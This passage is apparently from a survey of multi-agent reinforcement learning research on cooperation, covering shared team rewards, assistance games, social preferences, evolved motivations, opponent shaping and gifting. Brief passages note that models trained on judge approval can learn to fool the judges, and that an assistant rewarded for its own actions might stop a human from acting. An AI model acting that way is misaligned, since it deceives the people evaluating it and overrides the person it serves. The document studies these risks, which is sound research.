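The last column of the table shows a problem with the cooperative agents' play. After a point, the player who scored has to launch the next ball. If neither player ever chose to do so, the occasional random moves built into the test would restart the game after a little over 400 frames. When scoring earned nothing or lost points, the agents learned to avoid serving, because they could only lose points while the ball was in play. The two agents fully shared an interest in avoiding misses, but they could serve that interest by leaving the game idle.

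Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied what happens when only one of two agents has a shared reward. In their simplest stag hunt, each player gets 2 points if both hunt the stag, and a player who forages for mushrooms gets 1 whatever the other does. A player who hunts alone gets a lower amount, which they varied. Some agents learned from their own points, while the ones they call prosocial learned from the average of both players' points. This average amounts to a team reward, since halving the sum doesn't change which move is best.

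Suppose two agents get 2 points each if they hunt together, an agent that hunts alone loses 1, and an agent that forages gets 1. Each agent thinks its partner will hunt with probability p. A selfish agent expects 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is at least two thirds. A prosocial agent values the average of both agents' points, so a lone hunt is worth 0 to it. It expects 2p from hunting and 1 − p from foraging, so it hunts if p is at least one third.

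Suppose both agents start out thinking there is a 60% chance that the other will hunt. If both are selfish, both forage. Each sees the other foraging and becomes more pessimistic, so they never hunt. If one is prosocial, it hunts from the start. Its selfish partner sees this and starts hunting too once its estimate rises to 67%. The prosocial agent would stop only if its own estimate fell to 33%. If they revise their estimates at similar speeds, both end up hunting.

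Peysakhovich and Lerer's trained agents behaved much as this reasoning suggests. In the simple stag hunt, making one agent prosocial did almost as much good as making both prosocial. The prosocial agent also tended to earn more in the long run than it would have if it were selfish. Its selfish partner cooperated even though its own motives hadn't changed, so a group can behave well when very few of its agents have a shared reward. A researcher who tested only the group's behaviour might overestimate how much the training had changed the agents' motives.

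The benefit didn't extend to every game. In one game, five players each chose how much effort to contribute, and everyone's payoff depended on the lowest contribution. Sharing rewards hardly helped, even when all five players were prosocial. If the others contribute nothing, a player that contributes lowers its own payoff and helps nobody, so even a prosocial player has no reason to start. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent around a grid. While learning, agents kept running into it alone by accident, and a single prosocial agent soon learned to stay away like the others. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that in a true social dilemma a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent. A later section covers this danger with unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot, a set of test games.

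### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

Designers can also change the blend during training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, its system for playing Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. Copies of one network controlled the five heroes on a team, and a setting called team spirit determined how much they shared their rewards.

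If team spirit is τ, each hero receives (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 2. With a team spirit of 0.3, that hero gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and each teammate gets 0.6. With a team spirit of 1, all five get 2.

OpenAI started the setting at 0.3 and raised it to 1.0 as training went on. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), the low value reduced noise in the learning signal while the heroes learned basic skills, and the high value later directed them towards the team's success. This is a practical answer to the credit problem because agents first learn from rewards they can trace to their own actions, and are already competent by the time they share all rewards.

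In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and later won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. OpenAI then trained a second version, raising team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8. This version was winning over 98% of its games against the original before team spirit reached the planned value of 1.0, so excellent teamwork evidently didn't require complete sharing. We can't tell from these results how much the sharing contributed, because OpenAI adjusted other settings during the same runs, and Berner and colleagues don't claim that any of the values were optimal.

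As the heroes improved, they began to concentrate the team's resources on its strongest members, as good human players do. Like the lemon-eater in Checkers, a hero that leaves gold for a teammate loses nothing if the two share their rewards. But the heroes cooperated only within their team. OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's reward from each side's own, so a setback for the enemy was worth as much as a gain of the same size for the team. Macé and colleagues worry about this sort of contest between groups.

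### When the shared goal belongs to a human

In all of these games, the designers write the scoring rule, and the agents learn to score well. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant share a reward that depends on what the human wants. The assistant can't see the human's goal and has to work it out.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the human and the assistant the same reward at each moment, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and θ is the human's goal, which only the human knows. Chatbot training usually rewards answers that human judges like, so a model can gain by fooling the judges. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the goal was actually achieved, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the human, but it may learn something that helps it get more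 reward by watching carefully or asking a question.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. The assistant had to help a human build a house from a blueprint that only the human could see, and there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing a correct block or removing a wrong one earned both players a point, and the opposite actions lost one. If the assistant is only 30% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it immediately would lose 0.4 points on average (0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4), so it should usually watch the human for longer first.

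The researchers first used a standard reinforcement learning method to train assistants alongside a program that imitated human builders. The first assistant learned to build almost nothing. This was the credit problem again, and the hidden goal made it worse. The reward depended on the human's moves as well as the assistant's, and the clearest pattern early in training was that placing blocks usually lost points.

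Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding an assistant only for its own actions, as a designer might do to fix a lazy agent. With this change and a simpler network, the assistant built 3.5% of the house. But they warn that this reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might learn to stop the human from acting so that it could take those actions itself.

AssistanceZero separates guessing what the human wants from deciding what to do. One part of the network estimates which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts the human's next move. The program then simulates possible sequences of actions and chooses the one that looks best given those predictions. The assistant built 27% of the house, and the imitation human needed 158 building actions, down from 200 when it worked alone.

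The researchers also tested a version with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the human knocked out one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

An assistant trained this way learns to serve people, or at least imitations of them, which partly addresses Byrnes's worry that an AI raised among other AIs might care only about AIs. But Laidlaw and colleagues built their imitation humans from just 18 recorded sessions with five people, which is too little data to build a convincing model of everything a person wants.

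The larger difficulty is the reward. During training, a computer could check every block against the blueprint, but most of what people want has no blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots on written descriptions of tasks, with a simulated user that is given the task and a second language model that judges whether the assistant completed it. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. These are proposals, and an assistant might still learn to satisfy the judge instead of the user. A later section covers experiments that give language models a shared reward.

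### The cooperation that each reward produces

Agents with a team reward tend to learn a division of labour. They take whatever role raises the total, even one that seems bad for the agent taking it, and they can do this without representing a teammate as someone with interests. The agent in Fetch might represent its teammate as little more than something that sometimes blocks the corridor. If training ended, the lemon-eater would probably keep eating lemons out of habit, like the agent that kept collecting useless keys, but if training continued with an individual reward, it would soon stop.

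Individual rewards lead to the conditional cooperation that sceptics describe. The wolves learned to work together well, but only because hunting together earned them more reward. Agents like these are harder to exploit than agents that care only about the team's total reward.

In an assistance game, the assistant has to keep working out what another person wants, and it is rewarded when that person gets closer to their goal. If shard theory is right that agents come to value what they were attending to when the reward arrived, this scheme should be more likely than the other two to produce an agent that values another's success. But a person's goal may not serve their welfare. The assistant would help someone build a house on a flood plain as readily as anywhere else, whereas a friend might suggest a different site. The assistant also never has to give anything up, since it has no other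 use for its time.

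## Can concern for others be built in or evolved?

A team reward is one of many ways to make an agent's reward depend on other agents' results. Researchers call the part that depends on others a social preference. Unlike the threat of retaliation, it gives an agent a reason to help partners who can never help it in return, so it might address the sceptics' main complaint about individual rewards. Designers can write a social preference themselves or evolve one through selection.

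### How much weight others need

Suppose an agent in the original prisoner's dilemma maximizes 1 − a times its own payoff plus a times the other player's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3(1 − a) + 3a = 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − a) = 5 − 5a, so cooperating is better if a is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5a and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if a is above 0.2. When a is above 0.4, the agent therefore does best by cooperating whatever the other player does.

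| Weight on the other's payoff (a) | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

An agent with only a little concern for its partner, at a weight of 0.3, exploits cooperators and gives in to defectors, the reverse of what the copycat does. Two such agents could end up with one always cooperating and the other always defecting, and neither would gain by changing. The carer from the first section, which valued its partner's points at three quarters of its own, has a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43, so it is only just above the threshold.

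### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues used a different kind of social preference, inequity aversion, which they took from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. The agent loses reward whenever its results differ from other players' results:

U = r − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

Here r is the agent's own reward. Each average is over all the other players, counting zero for any who are not ahead of the agent (in the α term) or behind it (in the β term). Hughes and colleagues loosely call the α term envy and the β term guilt.

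In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator now gets 5 − 5β, so it prefers mutual cooperation if β is above 0.4. An exploited cooperator gets −5α, which is always less than the 1 point it would get by defecting too. With enough guilt, an agent does best to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, which makes the game a stag hunt.

In Cleanup and Harvest, players pick apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues instead had the agents compare running totals of recent rewards, which fade a little at every step. Even a small weight on guilt can then have a large effect, because one apple keeps reducing the agent's reward for many steps. The best values they found were 5 for α and only 0.05 for β. If the total fades by 2.5% a step, an apple that puts an agent one ahead of everyone else reduces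 its reward by 0.05 points of guilt at once, slightly less at the next step, and about 2 points altogether if nobody catches up, which is more than the apple was worth. In Cleanup, one way to stop the loss is to clean the water so that the others can eat.

The agent also receives the penalty as soon as it gets ahead, long before the harm free-riding does to the group has built up. Hughes and colleagues compare this to an early warning system.

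Guilt raised cooperation markedly in Cleanup, but envy did not. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little even when all five players had it, while envy helped much more and worked when only one player had it. Players in these versions of the games can fire a beam that fines whoever it hits, and the envious player used it on those who took too much. The other four had no social preferences and held back to avoid being fined, much as a selfish player cooperates with grim trigger to avoid retaliation.

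Envy hardly counts as concern for others, since an envious agent gains as much from pulling others down as from catching up with them. Its good effects also seem fragile. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained inequity-averse agents in a seven-player version of Harvest. The agents either almost stopped picking apples or fired at one another, and the group's total averaged −1,935 points.

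Agents can also have both concern for others and a dislike of unequal results. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined them in one formula:

u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In this formula, α is selfishness and ρ controls how much inequality matters. When ρ is 1, u is the weighted sum from the start of this section. Lower values of ρ make unequal results worth less. With equal weights and a ρ of 0.5, for example, 5 points each is worth 5, but 10 points for one player and none for the other is worth 2.5. Wei and colleagues applied the formula to each player's future rewards instead of its past ones.

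They trained pairs of agents ten times on a hard version of Cleanup in which half of all attempts to clean failed. With their formula, both agents learned to clean in nine runs. When each agent received the average of their two rewards instead, one agent did all the cleaning in every run and the other only picked apples. Both kinds of pair cleaned about the same amount in total, but the pairs trained with the formula collected 0.31 apples a step between them, compared with 0.18 for the pairs given the average reward.

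Wei and colleagues then varied the two settings separately. Greater altruism made agents clean more, while greater fairness changed how they divided the cleaning but had little effect on the total. In Harvest, most of the improvement came from altruism. Extreme altruism backfired in Cleanup because the work and the rewards both became very uneven. The agents also rarely punished free riders, so it isn't clear how they would fare with a selfish stranger.

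### A target for the balance

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how people like to see rewards divided between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle. At any moment, the angle is

θ = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward)

An agent's angle depends on how its reward compares with the average reward of the others. An agent with 3 points is at about 18° if the others average 1. Equal rewards give 45°, and an agent with nothing is at 90° if the others have something. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to the distance between its actual angle and the target. The target is 0° for a selfish agent and 90° for a pure altruist.

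McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. All the agents in some populations had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The equality score below runs from 0, when one player gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

| Targets in the population | Harvest: group reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: group reward | Cleanup: equality |
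|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied around 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied around 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The pure altruists earned a lot as a group, but a few of them ended up with nearly all of it. Each agent wanted only the others to have apples, but some had to collect them for the group to earn anything. Most of the population specialised in supporting the group, and a minority specialised in collecting the apples. These agents had learned fixed roles, which they kept whoever they were with.

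McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, because the typical member of a varied population earned more than the typical member of a uniform one. But their comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of diversity from that of altruism, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. The result in the table's last row could come from the average target as much as from the variation around it. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, the varied populations did slightly better in both games, but the differences were small compared with the spread between runs.

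Altruistic targets changed how individual agents behaved. In a varied population, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch alone. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and tended to go and clean while apples were still in view.

The angle is still an imperfect measure of concern for others because it depends only on the ratio between rewards. Five agents with one apple each meet a 45° target just as well as five agents with a hundred each. This may be part of the reason the 45° populations earned almost nothing in Cleanup. An agent with that target even loses reward when the others do much better than it does.

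### Judging others by one's own experience

The simulation gives all these agents the other players' rewards as numbers. Nobody can read a person's satisfaction this way, or the reward inside a machine built by another company. Mohamed and colleagues tested whether social preferences still worked when agents couldn't see the other players' rewards.

During training, each of their agents sees what the other agents observe and do, but only its own rewards. It learns from its own experience to predict its rewards, then uses the same method to estimate everyone else's. For example, an agent that has earned 10 points by walking through an open door will estimate a high reward for another agent that does the same. The agent uses these estimates in an ordinary social preference, such as guilt and envy or pleasure in others' gains.

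The approach resembles Millidge's account of empathy, in which a brain values someone else being hugged because it values being hugged itself. But in Mohamed and colleagues' agents, the estimate has no effect on behaviour until the designers add the social preference. The agents learn to understand others, and the designers give them a motive to act on that understanding, much as Cannell proposed for his simulated societies.

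The researchers tested the agents in a game called Escape Room. In the five-player version, at least three players must pull a lever at the same moment to open a door. Each player who pulls the lever loses 1 point, and anyone standing at the door when it opens gets 10. The best possible group total is therefore 2 × 10 − 3 = 17 points. Ordinary learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing. The best of the agents that estimated others' rewards reached 17, as did agents that could see the true rewards.

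In the game Cleanup, the most productive agents divided the work and rewards unequally. They could see the true rewards and took pleasure in others' gains. They collected about 1,530 apples, but the two poorest of the five did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. One design that used guilt, envy and estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but each agent did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples.

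This design also needed an estimate of how well each companion is likely to do next. Without it, an agent that has spent its time cleaning looks badly off, although it is about to eat. When the researchers let each agent see only a small window of the map, these estimates went wrong, the agents reacted to inequalities that didn't exist, and cooperation collapsed. Agents that were rewarded for others' gains, and used that reward only to decide which of their own actions to strengthen, did much better.

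Mohamed and colleagues also made two of five agents value an apple at 2 points instead of 1. The other agents couldn't know this and judged every apple by their own standard. The agents kept cooperating, and the poorest one still did better than when agents could see the true rewards. But all the agents wanted apples, and Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't handle agents whose rewards come from different events. People and AIs get satisfaction from very different events, so an AI that judged people by its own experience might help them get things they didn't want.

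### Preferences found by selection

Choosing α, β or an angle by hand requires the designer to know what sort of concern a game needs. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used simulated evolution to make the choice instead. This is the closest experiment to Hubinger's plan of imitating the pressures on human ancestors, although its simulated world is only an orchard.

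Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its actions, and a tiny reward network, which turns the recent rewards of all five players into an extra reward for the agent. Within its lifetime, an agent learns from its apples plus this extra reward. Over a much longer period, the program copies successful reward networks with small random changes. Whether concern for others evolves depends on how the program measures success.

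Wang and colleagues first gave each agent its own reward network, paired it with random companions, and selected the networks by each agent's own score. In Cleanup, these agents scored about nothing, no better than agents without reward networks. In Harvest, they did only moderately better than agents without them. An agent whose reward network makes it clean the water feeds its companions as well as itself, but a companion that stays in the orchard scores higher, so selection favours the companion's reward network.

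Two changes made concern for others advantageous. In one version, the program ranked agents by how cooperatively they had recently behaved and grouped those with similar rankings. Cooperators then mostly benefited other cooperators, and the groups did very well. Matching made no difference to agents without reward networks, so both the matching and the networks were necessary. This version relies on an accurate record of who cooperates, which fits the theoretical result, mentioned earlier, that evolution doesn't favour regard for others if nobody can observe it.

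The other version didn't need matching because all five players in a game received the same reward network. The program scored that network by the group's total while still selecting policy networks by individual score, a combination biologists call multi-level selection. A reward network could no longer be selected for leading its player to exploit others that had a different one. The groups did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-designed agents.

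The evolved preferences differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents found it rewarding when others got rewards. In Harvest, the networks were more complicated, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents had to make sure others weren't taking too many apples. A preference that evolved in one game might therefore do harm in another. Enjoying others' rewards is useful in Cleanup, but in Harvest it could encourage a group to pick too many apples.

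In these experiments, selection on individual success alone was not enough to produce concern for others. Concern evolved only when the researchers arranged who played with whom or scored the whole group. This is relevant to the argument that human evolution produced care through selfish selection, since choosing partners and living among relatives may have had the same effect on human ancestors.

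Softmax's comparison with the body leaves out kinship. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) built the effect of living among relatives into the agents' rewards. Each agent has a string of artificial genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus h times the other agent's payoff, where h is the fraction of positions at which their genes match.

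In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses c points and the other player gains b. Cooperating is worthwhile for the agent if hb > c, where h is the fraction of genes the two players share. This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to predict when animals will help their relatives. If the agent loses 3 points and the other player gains 5, h must be above 0.6, so agents with six genes must share at least four.

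Rosseau and colleagues created 64 agents, one for every possible string of six genes with two variants each, and had them all play each other. The agents could tell opponents apart but had no information about anyone's genes or past behaviour. Each learned to cooperate with sufficiently similar opponents and defect against the rest, at about the level of similarity that Hamilton's rule predicts. With costs of 3 and benefits of 5, an agent that follows the rule cooperates with 21 of the 63 others. Without the shared payoffs, all the agents defected.

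Reciprocity can't explain this cooperation, because the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and gave no weight to future ones. But the reward formula already makes helping relatives worthwhile, so the experiment mostly confirms that simple learners find this out. Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to a richer world where agents forage, fight and reproduce, and expect shifting alliances there. A reward like this would also give an AI no reason to help humans, who have none of its genes, unless its designers counted them as relatives.

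### What remains when the sharing stops

Most of these experiments test agents in the kind of game they were trained in. The results show that the agents learned to do what the reward favoured, but not whether they would show concern for others elsewhere. An agent that cleans the river in Cleanup may want its companions to eat, or it may have learned to clean whenever the water looks dirty, as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right. Researchers could test this by cutting the river off from the orchard, so that cleaning no longer helped anyone, and seeing whether the agent still cleaned.

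An experiment at OpenAI comes closer to such a test. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, argued that agents trained only to share might behave unpredictably when they first met a defector. Baker instead split the players into random groups in every game and gave each player random shares of its own and its group's rewards. A player might receive 60% of its own points and 40% of its partner's in one game, and keep everything it earned in another.

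Each player saw only a noisy version of these numbers, and some players' versions were more accurate than others. A player unsure whether it had a stake in its partner's success could learn something from the partner's actions, since a partner with a stake in the player's success has a reason to cooperate. Baker expected this to teach agents to respond to how others treated them.

After training, Baker turned the sharing off, told the agents so, and had them play the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained selfishly always defected. Those trained with random sharing cooperated with each other, and they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They had kept reciprocity, which a purely selfish player could also have learned.

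The uncertainty mattered more than the generosity. Players learned to defect when they both saw the same noisy numbers, but cooperated when they were equally uncertain and saw different numbers. In the second case, they often kept cooperating even with a program that always defected. Reciprocity never appeared when players always shared equally and knew it.

Baker's agents could also learn from watching others. In a group of three, an agent that sat out until the last round was more likely to defect against a player it had seen defect. Agents were less reliable at remembering who had treated them well over many rounds.

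In a harsher game called Oasis, three agents had to eat to stay alive, could attack each other, and had only enough food for two. Agents trained with random sharing died less often than selfishly trained ones. But in some versions, one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in a game, because the other two had formed an alliance and mostly kept it away from the food.

Baker also reports anecdotally that agents generally did better when they had no stake in each other's success but were told that their information was very uncertain. They seem to have cooperated partly because, as far as they knew, they might share in the other player's success.

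## What do agents learn when cooperation has to pay?

Baker's agents shared rewards during training but not afterwards. Other researchers train agents without shared rewards. These agents are mostly small networks that learn only from their own points, in games where cooperating could raise their scores. If they learn to cooperate, it is because of what their partners do in return.

### Why ordinary learners defect

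In naive multi-agent training, each agent learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents this way on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players lost 1 point if they both cooperated and 2 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector lost nothing and the other player lost 3. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round, which is enough to represent a strategy of copying the other player's last move.

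The agents put a weight of 0.96 on the next round. By the same calculation as before, a selfish player with these payoffs should cooperate with a copycat if that weight is at least one half. But the naive learners averaged −1.98 points a round over 50 runs, almost exactly what two constant defectors would get.

This happens because an untrained partner's moves have little to do with what the agent did last. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting against a partner that cooperates half the time regardless earns 3 points a round on average, and cooperating earns 1.5. So both agents learn to defect, and after that an agent that tries cooperating only loses points. Cooperating would earn more if the partner copied the agent's last move, but neither agent has had a reason to learn to do that.

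### Taking the other's learning into account

Becoming a copycat is worthwhile because of what it teaches the partner. Foerster and colleagues built this into a learning rule called LOLA, the best-known early example of opponent shaping. Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for agent 1's expected total reward, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policies. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to raise

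V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that agent 2 is about to make to its own policy. Each update works roughly like this:

1. Agent 1 calculates which way agent 2's policy will move if agent 2 takes one ordinary learning step.
2. It calculates how a small change in its own policy would alter that step. There is an effect because agent 2's rewards depend on what agent 1 does.
3. It calculates how much the altered step would raise or lower its own reward.
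4. It adds this amount to the usual reasons for changing its policy.

Suppose agent 1 is 80 percentage points more likely to cooperate after agent 2 has cooperated than after it has defected. In the first section's game, agent 2 loses at most 2 points now by cooperating and gains at least 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 extra points in the next round. Agent 2's next learning step will therefore move towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1. LOLA gives agent 1 credit for this benefit, so agent 1 has a reason to copy agent 2 more.

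LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points a round with each other. Their play matched tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. When LOLA agents had to estimate their learning updates from sampled games, they averaged −1.17 points and matched tit-for-tat 66.4% of the time.

| Pair | First agent's points per round | Second agent's points per round |
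|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

A selfish agent does better with LOLA whether its partner is naive or also uses LOLA. A more elaborate version that anticipated a LOLA partner's learning did no better. But LOLA also lets an agent get a better deal than a naive partner, which can't do the same.

Foerster and colleagues then tried the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent each earn a point for any coin they pick up, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. When LOLA agents could read each other's network parameters, which no company is likely to allow, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. When they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, compared with the 50% expected from agents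 that ignored colour.

LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, so two LOLA agents are wrong about each other. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) found a different weakness in POLA, a successor to LOLA. An opponent that searched thoroughly for its best reply could exploit POLA agents and earn more than it would have by cooperating.

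Their own remedy was to train against an opponent that always approximates the best reply, which made full cooperation the opponent's best choice. But they note that agents trained this way tend to rely on the opponent's leniency and may not learn to cooperate with copies of themselves. They therefore added training against copies, which they prove is equivalent to sharing rewards in symmetric games like these, so some of the cooperation came from a team reward.

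Opponent shaping does not always lead to cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If one only ever goes to hear Stravinsky, the other never gets rewarded for choosing Bach and learns to give in. In the experiments of *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), trained shapers exploited their co-players in every game, including the prisoner's dilemma. Advantage Alignment, a more recent shaping method that a later section covers, aims at cooperation between language models.

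### From extortion to cooperation

It was not obvious why an ability that makes agents good at exploiting others should lead two agents that have it to cooperate. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. It starts from extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter makes cooperation its partner's best option but keeps most of the gains.

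For example, suppose an extorter always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates only 60% of the time after its partner cooperates. In the first section's game, a partner that always defects gets 1 point a round. A partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting averages 1.7, and one that always cooperates averages 1.8. A partner that learns from its own points will therefore end up always cooperating, and the extorter will average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8.

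Meulemans and colleagues' agents play several games in a row against the same co-player, so they can observe how it changes between games. Their best strategy against naive learners is extortion. When two extorters meet, each rewards the other for cooperating more and neither gives in alone, which pushes both towards cooperation. An agent needs to train with both kinds of partner, because naive learners teach it to extort instead of simply defecting, and other extorters teach it to cooperate.

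This arrangement still requires designers to decide which agents learn quickly and which learn slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their networks remember the whole game so far, so they can change their behaviour during a game, while their parameters change only after it ends. Each network can therefore learn on both timescales.

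Each game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting the other player and −1 for being exploited. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed program, defined by five cooperation probabilities like the ones in LOLA's agents, but drawn at random. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

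The researchers tried two learning methods. One was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the other, called Predictive Policy Improvement, a network learns to predict the moves and rewards in a game. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards whichever move turns out better. It then retrains the network on the games it has played. This cycle repeats 30 times, with 20,000 new games each time.

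With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. The researchers then changed the set-up in two ways, running each version ten times:

- They removed the fixed programs, so that learning agents met only each other. The agents ended up defecting.
- They kept the fixed programs but told each agent at the start whom it was facing. The agents again ended up defecting.

The second result is more surprising, because the partners were just as varied as before. Weis and colleagues attribute it to the agents no longer having to infer from play what kind of partner they face. An agent that knows it is facing a fixed program can play the best reply from the start. It can keep a separate behaviour for other learners, and if it defects against them, they have nothing to extort.

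The researchers also reproduced the process one step at a time, using Predictive Policy Improvement:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed programs. It learned to identify a program early in the game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking advantage of the way it adapted within each game.
3. They took two extorters and trained them against each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other within a game, and over many games the changes to their parameters made this permanent.

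The standard algorithm produced the same pattern less reliably. The extorter it trained earned about 1.25 points a round against the frozen agent, compared with 1 point for steady mutual cooperation. When two of these extorters trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later went back to defecting.

Weis and colleagues think this could carry over to large language models, which also adapt within a conversation and train on varied material. That remains a conjecture, because their networks were tiny and they tested only the two-player prisoner's dilemma. (Varied co-players also help agents cope with strangers, which the next section covers.)

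Early in training in this experiment, when an agent had worked out that its partner was a fixed program that did not play like a copycat, it mostly defected. The training rewards this, because exploiting a program that can't respond always earns more reward. So the varied partners that taught the agents to cooperate with one another also taught them to exploit anyone who can't respond.

### Gifts that disappear

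An agent could also try to win over a partner with gifts. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) let agents give some of their reward to each other. The agents stayed selfish, and the gifts did not change the group's total reward. The tests mainly used the stag hunt, where two agents that hunted together got 2 points each, an agent that foraged always got 1, and an agent that hunted alone lost 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version.

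The larger the loss, the more confident an agent must be that its partner will hunt. By the same calculation as for Peysakhovich and Lerer's selfish hunters, hunting is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner hunts is above three quarters in the mildest version, seven eighths in the middle one and eleven twelfths in the harshest. Untrained agents rarely have partners that reliable. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs in each version, with and without the option of giving 10 points.

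| Points lost by a lone hunter | Pairs that learned to hunt together, no gifts | Pairs that learned to hunt together, with gifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

When the same pair played the middle version ten times in a row, gifts raised the figure from 0% to 19.7%. They helped less in larger groups, raising it from 5.1% to 7.4% with four players. Gifts slightly hurt in the mildest version, probably because the extra actions gave the agents more to explore.

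Wang, Beliaev and colleagues explain that a gift makes it less risky for the partner to try hunting. A lone hunter that loses 6 points but receives 10 ends up 4 ahead. This explanation is incomplete, because the partner receives the gift whatever it does, and a forager that receives it ends up 11 ahead.

The gifts did not last. In a single round, giving always leaves the giver with less than not giving, so selfish learners stop. The researchers prove that adding gifts creates no new stable outcomes in single-round games, so gifts can't make cooperation stable in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only stable outcome. An observer who watched these agents early in training might mistake the gifts for generosity, but the agents had not yet learned that giving left them with less.

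### Reputation

All the cooperation so far depends on the same two agents meeting again. If agents have reputations, one that cheats a partner can be punished by the next. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), players take turns deciding whether to give up c points so that someone else gains b points. If all reputations are public, cooperation can be stable when the weight players put on future points is greater than c/b. For example, if helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 3, the weight must be above one third.

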